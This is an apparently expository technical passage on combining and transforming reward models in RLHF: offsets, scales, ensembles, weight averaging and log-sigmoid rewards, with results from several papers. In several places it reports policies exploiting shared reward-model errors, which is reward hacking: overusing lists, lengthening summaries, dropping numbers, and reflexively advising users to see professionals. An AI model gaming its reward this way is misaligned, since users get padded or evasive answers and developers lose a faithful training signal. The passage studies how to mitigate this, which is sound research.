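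A fixed set of ratings doesn't by itself put scores on a common scale. The preference formula uses only which of two ratings is higher, so relabelling 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 50 would fit the comparisons equally well. Training on comparisons also pushes the preferred response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are mediocre. The paper therefore labels some of the data "good", "normal" or "bad" and trains the model to put its probability on ratings in the matching part of the range. Across four model sizes, this changed average accuracy on four benchmarks only slightly, by between −0.3 and 0.7 points.

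A judge's scores can be biased even when it is given explicit rating instructions. *RewardVerse* reports that a judge prompted with a fixed rubric for video quality rated videos 0.77 points too high on average, with a positive bias on 15 of 16 dimensions.

### Llama 2's rule for safety and helpfulness

The order of the steps matters as well as the choice of correction. *Llama 2* (2023) trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and chose between their scores before whitening them. A logistic function first turned each model's output into a number between 0 and 1. A response received its safety score as its reward if that score was below 0.15 or if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. The developers then applied the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which reverses the logistic function,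 and whitened the results (shifted and rescaled them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) to stabilize training and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

A threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a raw safety score of −1.73. Because comparisons don't determine the offset, the safety model could be stricter on some prompts than on others for no reason in the data.

Whitening doesn't put the two models' scores on a common scale either, because it comes after the rule has selected one model's score for each response, and it applies the same shift and factor to all the selected scores. Suppose an untagged prompt draws two responses. One has a safety score of 0.14, so its reward before whitening is $\log(0.14/0.86) = -1.82$. The other is safe, with a helpfulness score of 0.10, so its reward is −2.20. The response that failed the safety threshold receives the higher reward, and whitening preserves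 that order. Standardizing each model's raw scores before the selection would at least give the two rewards similar ranges, but a safe and very unhelpful response could still receive a lower reward than an unsafe one. Preventing that would require an explicit penalty large enough that every response that fails the safety threshold receives a lower reward than every response that passes it.

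## What experiments with reward-model ensembles found

If the members of an ensemble always ranked responses in the same order, correcting their offsets and scales would remove most of their disagreement. There would also be little reason to combine them, because best-of-$n$ would pick the same response with any one of them. An ensemble can only help if its members make different mistakes, so we first need to know how often they rank responses differently.

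### How far reward models agree

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this with their five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed determined a network's initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. They repeated this for models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing summaries consistent with their source document (XSum/NLI).

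Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Average accuracy rose with model size, from 65.8% to 71.4% on TL;DR and from 66.7% to 69.2% on Helpfulness. The models agreed much less when each picked the best of 16 responses sampled from a language model. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response.

| Size of both models | TL;DR, different pretraining | TL;DR, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining |
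|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Chance agreement would be about 6%. Differences in offset and scale cannot explain this disagreement, because neither affects which response a model scores highest.

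With only two responses to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed on 78% of TL;DR pairs if their pretraining differed and on 86% if it was the same. Two models that were each right 71.4% of the time and erred independently would agree on only 59% of pairs. The higher agreement suggests that the models share many errors, although some apparent errors may be mistakes by the raters.

These percentages can be converted into correlations. If two models' scores for the same prompt are Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, the probability that they order a random pair alike is

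$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Agreement of 78% corresponds to a correlation of $\rho \approx 0.77$, and 86% to $\rho \approx 0.90$. These values can be checked against the paper's average scores. Choosing the best of 16 summaries raised the score by 1.78 points under the model that made the choice. The chosen summary scored 1.58 points above average (89% as much) under models with the same pretraining, and 1.35 points above average (76% as much) under models with different pretraining. For Gaussian scores on equal scales, these percentages should equal the correlations, and they nearly do. The offsets cancel because each gain is a difference between scores for the same prompts.

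So the premise that such models rank responses the same way is only partly true, since they mostly agree on which responses are good but often disagree on which is best.

The disagreement grows when a developer trains a language model against one of the reward models. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and computed the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining. Agreement between reward models measured before training therefore overstates their agreement on the trained policy's responses.

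### What pooling five models gained

Each ensemble had five reward models, which came from different pretraining seeds in a *pretrain ensemble* and shared one pretrained model in a *fine-tune ensemble*. For the preference tasks, both types used the pair-sum penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to limit offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues standardized scores to display two example responses but describe no correction of scale before combining scores.

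A larger reward model trained on the same data scored the results. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which the larger model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

| Aggregator | TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | TL;DR, fine-tune ensemble | Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble | Helpfulness, fine-tune ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
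| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Average single model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

The TL;DR figures are for best-of-64 and the Helpfulness figures are for best-of-32. Every ensemble beat the average single model. On TL;DR, changing the type of ensemble while keeping the mean as the aggregator changed the result by 2.7 points, but changing the aggregator within the pretrain ensemble changed it by at most 1.7.

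Offsets left over after the penalty could have contributed to the minimum's weak results, but they clearly did not dominate. If they had been large enough for one model to always supply the minimum for a given prompt, the minimum would have done about as well as an average single model. In the pretrain ensembles, it instead achieved 64% of the mean's improvement over single models on TL;DR and 35% on Helpfulness.

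The minimum can also do worse than the mean when there are no offsets. Suppose each of five models scores a response at its true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with variance 1. The error in the combined score then has variance 0.20 for the mean, about 0.29 for the median, about 0.3 for the mean minus the standard deviation, and 0.45 for the minimum, which uses only the lowest score. The pretrain ensembles' results roughly followed this order, with the mean best, the minimum worst, and the other two in between.

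The minimum did better with weaker models. For pretrain ensembles of 220-million-parameter models on TL;DR, the minimum won 72.7% of comparisons, the mean won 72.1%, and the mean minus the standard deviation won 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance among the models may be a bigger problem in that setting. These differences are small, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior to the other aggregators overall.

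The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also prompted a language model, PaLM 2, to judge which of two responses was better. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble did significantly better than the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

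### Training against an ensemble

Reinforcement learning moves a policy further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ does, so errors in the reward can do more harm. The table shows the larger reward model's average scores on Helpfulness as the KL coefficient $\gamma$ fell, for policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards.

| KL coefficient $\gamma$ | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
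|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three eventually got worse as the penalty weakened, but the pretrain ensemble got worse later and by less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score was still rising at the smallest penalty coefficient tested.

Comparing rewards at the same $\gamma$ raises a problem of scale, because averaging imperfectly correlated scores narrows their spread. If five models have equal standard deviations and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their mean is

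$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4\rho}{5}}$$

times that of one model, or 0.90 times for $\rho = 0.77$. Training against the mean is then like training against a single model with $\gamma$ about 11% higher, and the effect grows as the models' agreement falls. Some of an ensemble's apparent robustness may therefore come from a stronger penalty. It can't account for the whole difference here, since a single model at $\gamma = 0.05$ scored lower than the pretrain ensemble did at half that coefficient. Plotting the reward against the KL divergence that the policy reached avoids the problem, and on such plots Eisenstein and colleagues also found that pretrain ensembles did better.

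Ensembles did not stop the policies from exploiting errors that the reward models shared. After training on Helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when any of three of its five members did so alone. In the preference data, only about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On XSum/NLI, where the reward was only for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

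These tests used the mean, but the median and the minimum can't fix an error that every member makes either. If all five models score a list above a better paragraph, all three methods rank the list higher. Centering and rescaling don't help, because they leave each model's ranking unchanged. A penalty for disagreement could reverse the order if the models disagree more about the list, but it has little effect when they all overrate it by a similar amount. Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same way.

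### Aggressive optimization with simulated raters

Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about cautious aggregators in a different setting. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Because the gold model could score any response, they could see exactly when optimizing against the smaller models began to reduce response quality.

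"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which allows a KL divergence of up to 8.4 from the starting policy, compared with 3.2 for the best-of-64 experiments on TL;DR. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score above the average for single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

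The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold model's zero lies. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but adding 10 to every score would turn it into a gain of 3%. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. In the noisy best-of-12,500 experiment, the three aggregators performed almost equally, beating single models on 57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2% of prompts.

The aggregators differed more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters) and noisy labels, the policy trained against the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained against single models. The win rate was 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty, though all three rates had standard deviations above 3 points. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty.

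Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it for both methods, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five scores varied during training. With noisy labels and the mean as the reward, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Fixed offsets can't produce this growth, because the offset for a prompt stays the same when the responses change. If offsets made up half of the starting variance and were uncorrelated with the rest, the other half must have grown fourfold. So the increase reflects disagreement about the responses themselves, which the penalty is meant to detect.

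The starting variance was much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. A difference in scale seems an unlikely cause, because random label errors narrow the gaps between a model's scores (to at most 1.10 when 25% of labels are wrong), which would tend to lower the variance.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a follow-up, tested a design that needs fewer computing resources, in which three score outputs share one language model. The gold score fell less with this design than with a single reward model. The paper compares the design with a full ensemble in a separate figure, partly because the reward scales differ. Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little difference between four and five, but the paper justifies using three by saying that they found no gain from a fourth or fifth.

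### The comparison that would measure the harm

The two main studies had different results for the minimum, and several differences between the studies could explain why. Coste and colleagues optimized much harder, against smaller models trained on noisier labels, conditions in which one model is most likely to overrate a bad response by a wide margin. Eisenstein and colleagues found that cautious aggregators had a small advantage for the weakest TL;DR models, which fits this explanation.

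They also treated offsets differently, which makes the results harder to explain. The ensembles with the pair-sum penalty gained less from the minimum than those of Coste and colleagues, whose paper doesn't say whether they normalized the scores. If they didn't, the models' offsets must have been similar enough that the minimum didn't come from the same model on most prompts, because it did better than single models. Measurements by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that sharing a pretrained model doesn't guarantee such similar offsets.

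Neither study reports results for one ensemble with and without an offset correction. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for all their preference-trained models and never trained an ensemble without the penalty, so their results can't show how much it helped. The argument that offsets harm ensembles in practice rests mainly on derivation, supported by measurements of how large the offsets are.

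A direct test would require few resources. One could score the same sampled responses with five trained reward models, then apply the minimum to the raw scores and to scores centered on each prompt's sample mean. The mean of the five scores would serve as a control, since centering doesn't change which response it selects. Any difference in quality between the responses chosen by the two minimums would come from the offsets. Coste and colleagues have released their code, and Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models, so much of the necessary material is already public.

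### Averaging weights instead of scores

There is also a way to combine reward models without combining their scores. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the models' internal parameters, or weights. They start several fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained language model and vary the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. Some runs also start from different checkpoints of an intermediate training stage. If the finished models have weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, the combined model has weights

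$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i.$$

This model gives each response one score and costs no more to run than a single reward model.

Two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can be combined by averaging their weights, because their weights stay close enough that models with weights in between are also accurate. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. On new TL;DR summaries, the accuracy of the weight-averaged model was about the same as that of averaging the two models' scores, and at least as high as the mean of their individual accuracies.

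WARM avoids the offset problem, but so does averaging scores. When the weights are close together, the combined model's score is approximately the mean of the individual scores:

$$r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{\phi_i}(x,y).$$

The combined model's offset is then approximately the mean of the individual offsets. Even where the approximation fails, it has only one offset per prompt, which cancels in best-of-$n$ and KL-regularized training.

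The scale problem remains. Suppose each model computes a score by multiplying a vector of features $f_i$ by output weights $\omega_i$. For two models, the combined score is

$$\tfrac14\,(\omega_1 + \omega_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2).$$

If model 1's output weights are twice as large as they should be, every term containing $\omega_1$ doubles. Model 1 then has more influence on the combined score, as it would in an average of scores. Runs with different learning rates could plausibly differ this way, because score gaps keep widening during training.

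Weight averaging can do better than score averaging when some labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels and found that the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on new summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. With many runs, the feature's contribution to the averaged score is proportional to $p_j$. In the weight-averaged model it is proportional to $p_j^2$, because both the feature and its output weight are averaged. A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts nine times as much as one that 30% learn, instead of three times as much. Features that help a model memorize wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so weight averaging suppresses them.

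The same formula implies that weight averaging narrows the gaps between scores, since $p_j^2$ is smaller than $p_j$ unless every run learns the feature. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues found that the best KL coefficient was lower for the weight-averaged model than for a single model, and attributed this to the averaged model's greater resistance to exploitation. Narrower gaps would also lower the best coefficient, even if the averaged model were no more resistant.

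In reinforcement learning on TL;DR, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The same prompted language model produced the training labels and judged these comparisons. WARM also did better than averaging scores, but the score-averaging ensemble had only two members, to limit computation. Using ten models instead of six delayed the eventual decline in quality but didn't raise peak quality. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four additional models were less accurate.

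Merging the weights leaves one model with one score, so a developer cannot take the minimum of the individual models' scores or penalize their disagreement. The method also requires models that share a pretraining run, which rules out the pretrain ensembles that performed best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A developer still has to combine scores when the models come from different pretraining runs.

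## Adding rewards after a log-sigmoid transformation

When reward models measure different qualities, a weighted sum lets a very high score on one make up for a poor score on another, so an extremely helpful but somewhat dangerous response can score highest overall. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by converting each score, before adding, into the logarithm of the probability that a rater would prefer the response to a chosen reference response. The sum is then highest for responses that are likely to beat the reference on every quality.

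### From a score to the probability of being good

Suppose every response to a prompt is either good ($G=1$) or not, and the developer wants the starting policy $\pi_0$ to produce only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of those responses is

$$p(y \mid x, G=1) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

Raising the last factor to the power $1/\gamma$ lets the developer choose how strongly to favour good responses. KL-regularized training on a reward $u$ produces a policy proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$. The two distributions match if

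$$u(x,y) = \log p(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

If raters had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model's score would be the log-odds of "good", and $u$ would be $\log\sigma(r)$. Comparisons say nothing about single responses, so Wang and colleagues define a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}(x) = r(x, y_{\text{ref}})$ is the reference value. The reward to train on is therefore

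$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The formula, called the log-sigmoid-centered transformation, comes from the paper's first theorem. Its slope is $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the probability that the response is not good. A small increase in score raises the reward by almost the same amount when the score is far below the reference, by half as much at the reference, and by about 5% as much when the score is 3 above it.

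Two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have raw scores 4.60 and 6.91 points above the reference value. At $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability, relative to the first, by $e^{2.31} \approx 10$. With transformed scores, the factor is $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can detect it reliably.

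The contrast is larger at the KL coefficients used in practice. For helpfulness, these ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw rewards and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed rewards. Over those ranges, the raw factor is at least 3,000, and the transformed factor is between 1.07 and 1.6.

### Why the offset has to go first

Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the reward model's offset. Without that step, the offset would pass through the nonlinear $\log\sigma$ and no longer cancel later, even with a single reward model. The table shows what happens to two responses with scores of 0 and 2 if the developer applies $\log\sigma$ to the raw scores.

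| Offset | Scores | Gap after log-sigmoid | Change in relative probability at $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5, −3 | 1.96 | 7.1 times |
| 0 | 0, 2 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 5, 7 | 0.006 | 1.006 times |

Training would push hard on a prompt with a low offset and hardly at all on one with a high offset.

When a developer adds two transformed scores, the offset can also change which response wins. Model 1 from the earlier examples scores responses a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and model 2 scores them at −1.5, 0.5 and 1. With a reference value of 0 for both models, the transformed sums are −2.01, −0.95 and −2.01, so b wins. If model 2's scores all rise by 4 and its reference value stays at 0, the sums become −0.39, −0.49 and −1.71, and a wins. A plain sum of the raw scores picks b in both cases, so the sensitivity to offsets comes from the log-sigmoid.

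### Being good on every quality

With several objectives, let $G_i = 1$ mean that the response beats a reference for objective $i$. Each objective can have its own reference response. The developer now wants responses that are good on all of them, which calls for $u = \log p(\text{all } G_i = 1 \mid x,y)$. Separate reward models don't determine this joint probability, because each one covers a single quality. Wang and colleagues assume that the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

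$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This is the second theorem. It doesn't require helpfulness and harmlessness to be unrelated across responses, which they plainly aren't.

Their example compares a response that beats both references with probability 0.9 to one that beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw log-odds sum to $\log 81$ for both responses, because $9 \times 9 = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \times 99$. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.4455, so training on the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

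This preference for balance fades when both scores are far below their references, because the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line there. Scores of −5 and −5 relative to the references and scores of −9 and −1 both have a raw sum of −10, and their transformed sums are nearly the same, at −10.01 and −10.31. Setting every reference very high would therefore bring back the weighted sum that the method was meant to replace.

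### Predicting the reference value

For harmlessness, a canned reply such as "I can't answer that" can serve as the reference, and Wang and colleagues used variations of it when they trained on harmlessness alone. No canned reply is a good answer to every request for help, so for helpfulness they used a high quantile of the scores that $\pi_0$'s own responses receive, by default the 85th percentile.

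They sampled 64 responses to each prompt, scored them, and computed the mean and standard deviation. They then trained two models to predict these numbers from the prompt alone. The reference value is

$$r_{\text{ref}}(x) = r^{\text{mean}}(x) + s\, r^{\text{std}}(x),$$

where $s$ selects the quantile. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, $s = 0$ gives the median, $s = 0.7$ roughly the 75th percentile, and $s = 1.04$ the 85th.

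Real scores may be far from Gaussian. Suppose 90% of responses to a prompt score 0 on harmlessness and 10% score −10. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the formula puts the 75th percentile at 1.1, above every response's score. A predicted reference also cancels the offset only to the extent that the prediction model has learned how the offset varies between prompts. If the prediction is wrong by 1 point, an offset of 1 point remains and goes through the log-sigmoid. Subtracting a quantile of freshly scored samples would avoid this, but it would require scoring a batch of samples for every new prompt.

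### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, which has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters (T5-base). They took prompts from the other half to train a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns a baseline network. They evaluated the results with a much larger T5 reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons and, in the single-reward experiments, also with a prompted PaLM 2 model.

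Training on a single transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw one at every KL divergence from $\pi_0$, under both judges. At matched KL divergence, the policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. They also relied less on tricks, such as the heavy use of lists that came from training on the raw helpfulness reward and the frequent advice to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer that came from training on the raw harmlessness reward.

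An ablation on helpfulness tested the two steps separately. Centering alone made no difference, as expected with KL-regularized training. Applying the log-sigmoid without centering, which sets the reference value to 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the transformation has no effect when the reference value is far too high, and makes the reward level off before the responses are good when it is far too low. Because the reward's offset is arbitrary, a fixed value of 0 can be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

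For the two rewards together, the baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores,

$$w\, r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{harm}},$$

with $w$ tuned between 0.1 and 0.9. The best value was 0.5 for best-of-$k$ sampling, with $k$ up to 191, and 0.6 for PPO. To match these, Wang and colleagues set both references to the median for best-of-$k$ and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. A response won if the large judge scored it above the median of $\pi_0$'s responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

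The transformed sum won more often than the weighted sum in both settings. Best-of-$k$ stays close to $\pi_0$ and so has little room to exploit the reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to the fact that the transformed sum favors balanced responses. The responses it selected tended to have similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores, whereas the weighted sum often picked responses that were strong on one and weak on the other. The gap grew in PPO with a weak KL penalty because the weighted sum led to heavy exploitation. The policy reached very high harmlessness scores and then exploited the helpfulness model more than it had when helpfulness was the only reward.

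The baseline was fair, because offsets do not affect it and tuning $w$ corrects any constant ratio between the two models' scales. So the gain must come from the curve and its effect on particular prompts. But the criterion for winning favours the transformed sum, because it measures exactly what that sum maximizes. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness needs a different test.

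### When the reward model is overconfident

The transformation assumes that each reward model's Bradley–Terry scale is correct, so the objectives share a common unit only if each model's probabilities are accurate.

Errors above the reference do little harm. If a model's gaps are five times too wide, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.999, and its logarithm rises by only 0.22. In the running example, multiplying model 2's scores by 5 makes c win under the raw mean, but b still wins under the transformed sum.

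The same error has a large effect below the reference. The model with gaps five times too wide turns a true probability of 0.2 into 0.001, which lowers the reward by 5.3 points. Milder errors can also change which response is chosen. Suppose one response has true probabilities of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another has 0.5 for both. The products are 0.27 and 0.25, nearly a tie. If the harmlessness model's gaps are three times too wide, it turns 0.3 into 0.07, and the second response's product becomes 3.8 times the first's.

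A model with reward gaps that are too narrow has the opposite effect. If raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, a well-fitted harmlessness model never assigns a probability below 0.1. After the transformation, even the most dangerous response scores only 1.6 points below one whose reward equals the reference.

Some evidence suggests that overconfidence is common. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's predicted probability that a response beats a reference with the win rate according to another language model. The two rose together up to a prediction of about 0.8, but higher predictions were much less informative about the win rate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that adding label noise to a reward model's training data reduced its calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities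 and actual accuracy. Label noise narrows the gaps between rewards, so the gaps were probably too wide without it.

If a reward model's scores are all too large by the same factor, dividing them by a temperature fitted on held-out comparisons would correct this before the log-sigmoid step. This correction requires scores that can be read as log-odds. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) excludes two models trained by quantile regression from its calibration tests on RewardBench 2 because their outputs can't be read as log-odds.

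One could also use $\log q_i$, where the quantile $q_i$ is the share of $\pi_0$'s responses that a response beats. Balashankar and colleagues point out that, for one reward, this gives the objective of best-of-$n$ distillation, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling. Relative to $\pi_0$, the best of $n$ responses has density $n q^{n-1}$, and training on $\log q$ gives a policy with density proportional to $q^{1/\gamma}$, so the two match when $\gamma = 1/(n-1)$. Adding $\log q_i$ over objectives would still favor balanced responses, without relying on any reward model's scale. But when responses barely differ in harmlessness, as with soup recipes, it would give those trivial differences as much weight as real ones.

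The log-sigmoid works well when the recipes barely differ in harmlessness. If all their harmlessness scores are within 0.1 points of each other and close to the reference, differences in harmlessness can change the sum by only about 0.05.

### The reference value as a hidden weight

The sum of transformed rewards has no explicit weights. Wang and colleagues see no clear way to interpret such weights and adjust the reference values instead. Lowering an objective's reference value makes its transformed reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other objectives.

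The slope of the log-sigmoid measures the size of this effect. Suppose helpfulness scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, and a response scores 1 point above the median. With the median as the reference, the slope is 0.27. With the 75th percentile, which is 1.35 points higher, the slope is 0.59, so the change of reference more than doubles the weight of helpfulness for this response. On a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same change would barely alter the slope for a typical response. A developer who picks one quantile for all prompts therefore gives helpfulness a weight that varies across prompts and responses.

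The choice of reference also determines what counts as "good". If every answer that $\pi_0$ gives to a dangerous request is harmful, half of them still score above the median, and with a median reference that half counts as more likely harmless than not. Wang and colleagues used the median for harmlessness in the combined best-of-$k$ experiment. Using a canned refusal as the reference would have preserved the ordinary meaning of "harmless", but it can be a poor standard for harmless requests, where a refusal is no safer than an ordinary answer.

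### When judgements are not independent

For a fixed prompt and response, only the raters vary, so independence means that knowing a rater's verdict on helpfulness doesn't help predict the verdict on harmlessness. This is plausible when separate groups judge the two qualities, but less so when one person judges both, because an overall impression can colour both verdicts (a halo effect). Language models used as raters show a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

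In Wang and colleagues' example, the balanced response ranks higher even if the two properties are dependent. Its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.9, so its chance of being good on both is between 0.8 and 0.9. The other response, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, has a chance between 0.44 and 0.45, so the balanced response is at least 1.78 times as likely to be good on both. Dependence could change the ranking in closer cases. If both probabilities are 0.5, the chance of being good on both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, but the formula always gives 0.25.

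A more practical problem is that the sum double-counts overlapping objectives. If a developer adds a reward for "informative" to one for "helpful" and raters treat them as the same thing, the probability of being good on both is just the probability of being good on one, but the sum includes its logarithm twice. For the same reason, the transformed sum doesn't suit an ensemble, whose members all estimate a single judgement. Five identical members would give five times the correct reward, which has the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by 5.

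### Later tests and alternatives

Fu and colleagues compared the transformation with other ways of reshaping a single reward. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass through the data. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting policy's, and the average score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

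| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the 85th percentile | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid, centered on sampled responses | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse seen with the raw reward, but the policy still ended up slightly worse than the starting one on AlpacaEval. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have both a ceiling and a floor, because very large values destabilize the network that PPO uses as a baseline. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing floor, because the two transformations also used different references, and a lower reference makes the reward level off sooner. The KL coefficient was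 only 0.005, a quarter of the smallest Wang and colleagues used for transformed helpfulness. The experiments do support centering, since an uncentered sigmoid did much worse than one centered on a single sampled response.

Fu and colleagues used a sigmoid but did not combine rewards. Adding sigmoid values can rank responses differently from adding log-sigmoid values. A response with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 has the same sum as one with 0.5 and 0.5, but the log-sigmoid sum favours the second because the product of its probabilities is about 25 times as large.

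In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on the same Anthropic data. They left the helpfulness score unchanged and transformed only the harmlessness score $r$, doubling it below a threshold $\tau$ and replacing it with $\log(1 + r - \tau)$ above. A judge compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the judge preferred the new policy in 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it preferred the new policy in 52% of the comparisons that were not ties.

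Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a threshold of 0 for every prompt and consider this more principled than a reference that depends on the prompt. It is hard to see why this would hold for a model trained on comparisons, since a fixed zero gave worse results in Wang and colleagues' ablation. Part of the gain may come from giving harmlessness more weight, because the baseline added the two scores without tuning. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues doubled low harmlessness scores but kept high ones linear, the preference rate, with ties counted as half, was 57% for harmlessness and 59% for helpfulness, compared with 61% and 52% for the full method. They did not test the log-sigmoid.

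Other recent methods penalize a weak objective directly. *RVPO* (2026) replaces the mean of the rewards with a soft minimum across objectives, similar to the formula for cautious ensembles. With 5 to 17 rewards from a judge that checked separate criteria, it scored higher on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, than a method that averages the rewards. As with ensembles, the soft minimum requires rewards with comparable zeros and scales.

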